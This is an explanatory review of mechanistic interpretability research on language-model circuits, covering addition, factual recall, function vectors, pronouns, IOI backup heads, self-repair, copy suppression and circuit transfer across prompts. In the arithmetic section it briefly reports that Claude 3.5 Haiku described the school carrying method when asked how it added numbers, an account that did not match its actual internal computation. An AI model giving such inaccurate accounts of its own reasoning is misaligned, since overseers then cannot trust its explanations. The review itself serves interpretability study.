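These accounts can be reconciled, since a neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 implements a heuristic, and its response is also periodic, repeating every 10 numbers. Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs for its model Claude 3.5 Haiku show a similar mixture. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the rough size of the sum, another uses the fact that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, and the two combine to produce 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, its answer described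 the school method of carrying the one. Nanda was right to expect periodic representations, but his formula describes only part of the computation.

Addition may also share components with sequence continuation. When Lan and colleagues removed the heads that Llama-2-7B uses to continue sequences, the model failed on 98 to 100% of two-digit additions, depending on the sequence. When they removed random heads, it failed on 33%. They removed large sets of heads, so this does not show that the two tasks use the same algorithm. Arithmetic is now a common enough task that *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes it alongside IOI.

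### Factual recall

Problem 2.6 is to find which heads, or ideally which neurons, a model uses to recall a fact. In December 2023, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported how Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. Early attention heads gather the parts of the name at its last token. The next few MLP layers add information about the athlete, including the sport, and later heads move the sport to the end of the prompt. The team could not explain how the MLP layers look up the sport. The simple explanations they tested failed, and they suggested that a lookup of unrelated facts may have no intermediate steps for people to interpret.

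The later stage is not simple either. In 2024 Bilal Chughtai, Alan Cooney and Nanda studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some components raised the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, and others raised the scores of countries in general. "Italy" scored highest because both groups of components raised its score.

Anthropic's attribution graphs show how a newer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, combines facts. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This identifies an intermediate step between the two facts, but how the model looks up each fact is still unexplained.

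Khadka's automated search program found a circuit for prompts like "The capital of France is", but a list of connections does not explain how the model gets from France to Paris. Even after a little training on the task, the circuit had 650 connections and was the least faithful of the circuits for the seven new tasks. Khadka says nobody had published a sparse circuit for this task, but *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) lists it among the tasks with known circuits.

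### Few-shot learning

In 2022, Anthropic researchers proposed that induction heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. But given "hot: cold, tall: short, up:", a simple induction head can only help reproduce the format, because the answer, "down", does not appear earlier in the prompt.

Eric Todd and colleagues found a better candidate in 2023. In GPT-J, a small number of heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite". The team averaged each head's output over many prompts and summed the averages to make a "function vector". When they added this vector to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples, the model often performed the task.

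In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models. Removing the function vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than removing the induction heads, especially in the larger models. Many function vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, so induction, the simpler mechanism, may help function vector heads develop. Problem 2.34 is partly solved. Function vectors show how a model represents which task to do, but not how later layers use that information to turn "up" into "down".

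### Pronouns

For problem 2.11, Nanda recommended rhetorical questions such as "Lina is a great friend, isn't". Chris Mathwin, Guillaume Corlouer and colleagues used such prompts at a weekend hackathon that Nanda judged in January 2023. They found a circuit in GPT-2 Small that kept 65% of the model's performance with 5% of its combinations of heads and positions. Nanda thought the 5% was less impressive than it seemed, since most positions in the sentence do not matter. He also questioned their corrupted prompts, which replaced the name with "That person". A name of the opposite gender would have separated the components that identify gender from those that only detect a name.

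In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied a harder version in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In one example, a technician uses "they", the next sentence calls a customer "she", and the model must then choose a pronoun for the technician. It could use the pronoun given for the technician, repeat the most recent one, or follow the stereotype that technicians are men. For each possibility, the team searched the residual stream for directions along which copying values from another prompt changed the answer as expected. They found evidence of all three mechanisms, and a combination of them accounted for 91 to 99.5% of the models' behaviour. But the directions for using the given pronoun and for following the stereotype overlapped so much that the method could not clearly separate them.

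### The remaining problems

Problem 2.36 asks why a few coordinates of the residual stream have much larger values than the rest. In 2024 Mingjie Sun and colleagues described an extreme case in which a handful of activations, often at the first token, are up to 100,000 times larger than typical ones. Setting them to zero ruins the model, but fixing them at their average values does almost no harm, so they act as constants and carry little information about the text. Nanda's question, however, is about coordinates that are large at many tokens. He mentioned an argument by Anthropic researchers that Adam, the usual training algorithm, causes these large values because it treats each coordinate separately. Prannay Kaul and colleagues supported this argument in 2024 by changing the algorithm, which largely removed these values.

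Several other problems have partial answers. Niklas Stoehr and colleagues linked memorised paragraphs in a small GPT-Neo model to an early attention head that focuses on rare tokens. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues found heads that copy a word's meaning instead of its exact tokens and also help with translation. Anthropic researchers explained how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line to decide where to break it. No published circuit was found for email addresses, capital letters after full stops or HTML tags.

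| Task | Problem and rating | Best published answer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 2.11 (B) | Mathwin and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 Small | How the model gets from a name to a gender |
| Closing brackets | 2.13 (B) | Gao and colleagues' circuit in a weight-sparse model | A circuit in an ordinary model |
| Closing HTML tags | 2.14 (B) | None found | The whole circuit |
| Methods that fit an object's type | 2.15 (C) | Gao and colleagues' partial circuit for telling sets from strings, also in a weight-sparse model | A circuit in an ordinary model |
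| Turning names into email addresses | 2.5 (B) | None found | The whole circuit |
| Capitals after full stops | 2.7 (B) | None found | A test of Nanda's prediction that one direction means "begins with a capital letter" |
| Counting objects in a text | 2.8 (B–C) | Anthropic's account of counting characters | Whether counting objects works the same way |
| Memorisation | 2.9 (C) | Stoehr and colleagues' early head | How the model stores the text |
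| Induction heads in GPT-2 Small | 2.1 and 2.10 (B) | Wang and colleagues' account of which heads feed them | An explanation in terms of the weights |
| Translation heads | 2.32 (B–C) | Feucht and colleagues' meaning-copying heads | An account of the heads in GPT-J that Nanda pointed to |
| Pattern-matching heads | 2.33 (C) | The same heads | How they recognise more abstract patterns |
| Outlier dimensions | 2.36 (C) | Kaul and colleagues' training experiments | Whether the coordinates also mean anything |

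### Tasks that other researchers chose

Some of the best-known circuits are for tasks that Nanda did not list. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Attention heads bring in information from earlier in the sentence, and MLP layers 8 to 11 contribute most to the answer. Patching all the connections outside the circuit left performance unchanged. Researchers have since used the circuit to test newer methods, as Nanda hoped they would with such circuits. For example, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests Anthropic's attribution graphs on it.

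Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak found a circuit for Python docstrings, the notes that describe what a function does, in a four-layer model with attention heads but no MLP layers. The circuit predicts the name of the next argument to be described. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) looked at how the model makes a verb agree with its subject. At the same hackathon as the pronoun project, Joseph Miller and Clement Neo found a single neuron in GPT-2 Large that is crucial for predicting "an".

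Punzo and colleagues chose a task that depends more on meaning. The model should predict a person after "The victim was examined by the" and a thing after "The victim was blinded by the". They compared the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people with the average for a similar number of nouns for things, in GPT-2 Small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The models got both prompts in a pair right only 45 to 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the team used only those pairs to look for circuits.

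Recovering 85% of the effect took 1.7% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and 7 to 13% in the other models. Removing just the 20 most important connections destroyed the behaviour in every model. Most of the important components were MLP layers, and attention heads mattered much less. This supports the suspicion that the circuit diagrams for IOI and acronyms were made up of attention heads partly because both tasks consist of copying words or letters.

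The circuits also depended on the prompts that Punzo and colleagues used to find them. When they changed the sentences and asked for proper names instead of common nouns, GPT-2 Small was still right 86% of the time, but its circuit only 5%.

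## Backup heads, negative heads and whether a task has one circuit

Punzo and colleagues' circuit did not hold up when the wording changed. Most of Nanda's follow-up problems on IOI are about whether the best-known circuit has similar limits, or whether it stays the same when a researcher removes part of it, retrains the model from a new random start or changes the sentence.

### Backup heads and dropout

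Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking that they had not missed any name movers. They ablated all three known name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Of the eight backup heads in the team's diagram, four behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to "John".

Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. In problems 2.23 and 2.24, Nanda asked whether this guess is right. He suggested looking at GPT-Neo, a model of similar size trained without dropout. An informal experiment found some compensation between induction heads there too.

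*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gave firmer evidence. The researchers studied a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner plays. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from a later attention layer whose contribution grew. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer but lowered it less after the ablation.

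Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, though dropout might still strengthen it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favor networks that still work without them, but they did not test this.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of one narrow task. They compared the change in a head's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the right token's logit, with how much the logit really changes when the head is gone:

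self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete, unlike the nearly complete repair on IOI. It also varied widely between tokens. For a single head, later components might make up for almost none of the loss on one token and overcorrect on another, where the model did better without the head.

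Problem 2.18 is whether the earlier heads in the IOI circuit also have backups. They probably don't. When Wang and colleagues removed all four S-inhibition heads from the circuit, its logit difference fell from about 3.1 to 0.24, and removing the three duplicate token heads lowered it to 0.60. Removing whole classes of heads from the full model had broadly the same effect. Rushing and Nanda also observed informally that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to have replacements.

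### Where self-repair comes from

One source of self-repair is LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream before the model turns it into logits. The model divides the vector by a number proportional to its length. When several components favour the same answer, their outputs point in similar directions, so removing one of them shortens the vector. The model then divides by a smaller number, which makes everything that remains count for more. If S is the scaling factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it, and no later component reacts:

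change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

In an invented example, the original logit is 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other head or neuron behaves differently.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but they treat this as a rough guide. The type of ablation also matters, because setting a head's output to zero changes the vector's length more than replacing it with an average or with the output from another text. Zeroing one Pythia head could even raise the right token's logit.

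The other source they identified is anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. If a researcher ablates the early component, the later one stops subtracting. The logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, so the self-repair is 0.7.

A few neurons account for much of this compensation. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet in over 40% of the cases studied, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. The neurons responsible vary from prompt to prompt. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly in both directions, so the few large changes explain only part of the compensation.

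Neither mechanism seems to exist only to compensate for failures. Rushing and Nanda found that backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text without any ablation, although on IOI prompts they do appear to act only as backups. The backup heads also started copying names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that the name movers, which mostly come earlier, usually act on it first and then cancel it. This would produce backup behaviour without any training for robustness. It would not explain the S-inhibition heads, whose function depends on a longer chain of earlier steps.

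Ablation can mislead a search for circuits because it measures only the damage left after the rest of the model has reacted. Judged by ablation alone, the three name movers would seem almost irrelevant to IOI. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuit discovery in general, because it only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components usually matter so much more than the others that partial repair doesn't hide them. Components near the cut-off may still be misclassified. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, holding LayerNorm's scale fixed, or using path patching.

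### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues speculated that the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, help the model hedge against confident mistakes. In Problem 2.22, Nanda asks what the heads do outside IOI and whether they ever help.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, answered this for head 10.7. Given "All's fair in love and", the model ought to predict "war":

1. Earlier components predict "love", a word that is already in the text.
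2. Head 10.7 detects this prediction and attends back to "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

Head 10.7 does the same in IOI, where it lowers the score of "Mary" because the name movers predict that name and it already appears in the text. This hurts performance on IOI but improves the model's predictions across ordinary text. For example, it helps the model choose "passwords" instead of a third "Adobe" in "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords". McDougall and colleagues sampled cases from the 5% in which the head affected predictions most. Among the sampled cases in which the head helped, 80% fitted this pattern.

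The head's weights show the same behaviour. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. When McDougall and colleagues gave the head a vector representing the prediction of a particular token, it attended most strongly to that token in 95.7% of cases.

To measure how much of the head this explains, they removed everything except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted would come next, and only the part that lowered those tokens' scores. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original:

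effect explained = 1 − (shift with only copy suppression left / shift with the head's whole direct effect ablated)

The result was 76.9%. This evidence is far broader than a test on one kind of sentence, but it applies to one head rather than a whole circuit.

Copy suppression is also a form of anti-erasure. When a researcher ablates the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's contribution before and after the ablation and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair on IOI. The backup heads, by contrast, attend more to a name when the name movers are ablated than when the name movers are copying it.

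It is still unclear what the backup heads respond to. Most of them changed little when the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary" was removed from their input, so some other part of the signal must control them. Problems 2.19 and 2.23, on the general pattern behind backup behaviour, are only partly solved.

The account also does not explain exactly when head 10.7 will suppress a word, by how much, or why training produces such heads. Removing the head's direct effect turns GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which supports the idea that the head is there to hedge. The head could also exist mainly to correct crude copying by earlier layers. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker ones in Pythia models, but did not work out their mechanism in detail.

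### Other seeds, models and wordings

Problem 2.17 is to find out whether the same IOI circuit appears in five copies of GPT-2 Small that researchers at Stanford trained from different random starts. No one seems to have published a comparison of the full circuits. McDougall and colleagues did find strong negative heads in the Stanford models, so at least that part recurs. Individual neurons recur much less often. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starts and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently responded to the same inputs.

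A model's algorithm for a task may be more stable than the heads that carry it out. Also in 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues followed circuits for IOI and other tasks through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The heads doing a given job changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Problem 2.21 concerns a possible exception, GPT-Neo, which seemed to Nanda to do IOI mainly with MLP layers. This apparent difference still has no published explanation.

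Even within one model, the circuit may depend on how a researcher words the task. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote several versions of IOI, for example with three people instead of two, in the passive voice, or with "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names, and compared them in pairs. They ran an automated search on each version, kept the top 5% of connections as its circuit, and tested that circuit on the other version in the pair. They counted a circuit as transferring if it did about as well on the other version as that version's own circuit.

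| Model | Pairs that transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The one-way results are hard to interpret. Rai and colleagues point out that one mechanism may contain the other, as when a circuit for three people also handles two, or that two distinct mechanisms may partly overlap. Only the pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are strong evidence of different mechanisms. GPT-2 Small also gets over 94% right on most versions of the task but only 61% with three people, so the three-person circuit partly describes a model that is failing. The circuits for continuing repeated sequences, by contrast, transferred both ways in all three models.

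Their other experiment raises a more basic problem with faithfulness as a test. They combined two tasks, two-number addition and entity binding, and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in a particular box. A faithfulness score of 1 means the circuit matches the whole model, and a score below 0 means it does worse than a baseline with no intact connections.

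| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The search returned one circuit that was faithful to both tasks, although the circuit for each task alone could not do the other task. Almost all of the combined circuit's connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. A high faithfulness score therefore can't show that a task has a single mechanism, because a circuit that merges two mechanisms can score as high.

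Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, a method that groups prompts by which connections matter for each one, then finds a circuit for each group. It separated the versions well in the seven pairs, from IOI and entity binding, whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. The researchers also set the number of groups in these tests, which they could do only because they already knew how many versions there were. According to Rai and colleagues, Gabriel Franco and colleagues (2026) also found several circuits for IOI, and argue for studying circuits for individual prompts and choosing representative ones.

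Other work found that tasks share more of their circuits than these results might suggest. In 2023 Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick showed that GPT-2 Medium uses a circuit much like the IOI one. They then studied a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and must give the colour of one of them, and found that about 78% of the heads in the two circuits were the same. GPT-2 Medium got the colours right only 49.6% of the time, but adjusting four heads to act as they do in IOI raised this to 93.7%. This improvement is strong evidence that the shared heads do similar work in both tasks.

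The two findings are compatible because Merullo and colleagues compared heads, while Rai and colleagues compared connections. Even the circuits that did not transfer in either direction typically shared 45% of their combined connections. The same heads can serve many tasks, as the overlap between the acronym and IOI circuits also suggests, but how they work together varies with the prompt. A diagram based on one set of templates may therefore not cover the whole task.

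### Prompts that make the model fail

Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict which prompts would cause GPT-2 Small to make errors. Since the model finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, repeating both should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original prompts. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

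The prediction was right, but the circuit does not explain why the model still succeeds on most of these prompts. The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", and problem 2.26 is to explain why. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such simple examples without the circuit. The weakness seems specific to small models. On one of Rai and colleagues' versions of IOI, which adds a similar sentence, GPT-2 Small gets 68.4% of prompts right, while the two larger models get 99.8% and 100%.

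In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) instead ran GPT-2 Small on 300 IOI prompts and used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that were more active when the model failed. The strongest such feature was one for cryptographic keys. It responded to prompts in which one person gives another "the keys", and the model failed on 93.3% of those, compared with 7.5% of the rest.

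When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the feature, accuracy on these prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, so the feature was a sign of the failures and not their cause. The feature is therefore not good evidence that the model confuses door keys with encryption keys. With other random samples of prompts, the model still made errors on "the keys", but a different feature usually ranked first.

Their scoring may explain part of the effect. They counted an answer as wrong unless the model's first word was the right name, whereas Wang and colleagues compared only the scores of the two names. "The" is a natural word after "gave the keys to", but it would count as wrong even if the model still scored "Mary" above "John".

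### The first MLP layer, induction heads and memory

One of the things that confused Nanda was why GPT-2 Small depends so heavily on its first MLP layer (2.28). On IOI, ablating this layer makes the wrong name more likely than the right one, while ablating any other single MLP layer does little harm. Nanda suspected this was because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits. These are different jobs, so the first MLP layer may convert each token's initial vector into a form that later layers can use.

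McDougall and colleagues relied on this idea when they analysed head 10.7. They treated the first MLP layer's output for a token as its "effective embedding", the vector that later layers read as the token's identity. Their results from the weights matched the head's behaviour on real text, which supports Nanda's explanation. The successor head that Gould and colleagues studied in Pythia also reads the first MLP layer's output. But Pythia uses separate matrices for embedding and unembedding, so a shared matrix can't be the only reason for such a layer.

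Problem 2.27 is to explain why models have so many induction heads. Connor Kissane and colleagues, including Nanda, found part of the answer in 2024 using sparse autoencoders. In GPT-2 Small, head 5.5 mostly continues text after a short match, while head 5.1 specialises in longer matches. Heads that look redundant on a simple test may therefore do different jobs, though this explains only some of the induction heads.

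Problems 2.29 to 2.31 concern the limited space in the residual stream. Nanda wondered whether models devote some parameters to removing information they no longer need. McGrath and colleagues saw a possible case in late MLP layers, which partly cancel what attention layers add. But these layers could also be lowering the score of a likely answer to correct overconfidence. Jett Janiak and colleagues found a clearer example in 2023, in a four-layer model where certain heads consistently remove the output of an earlier head. It is not yet known whether GPT-2 Small removes the output of previous token heads once the induction heads have used it (problem 2.31).
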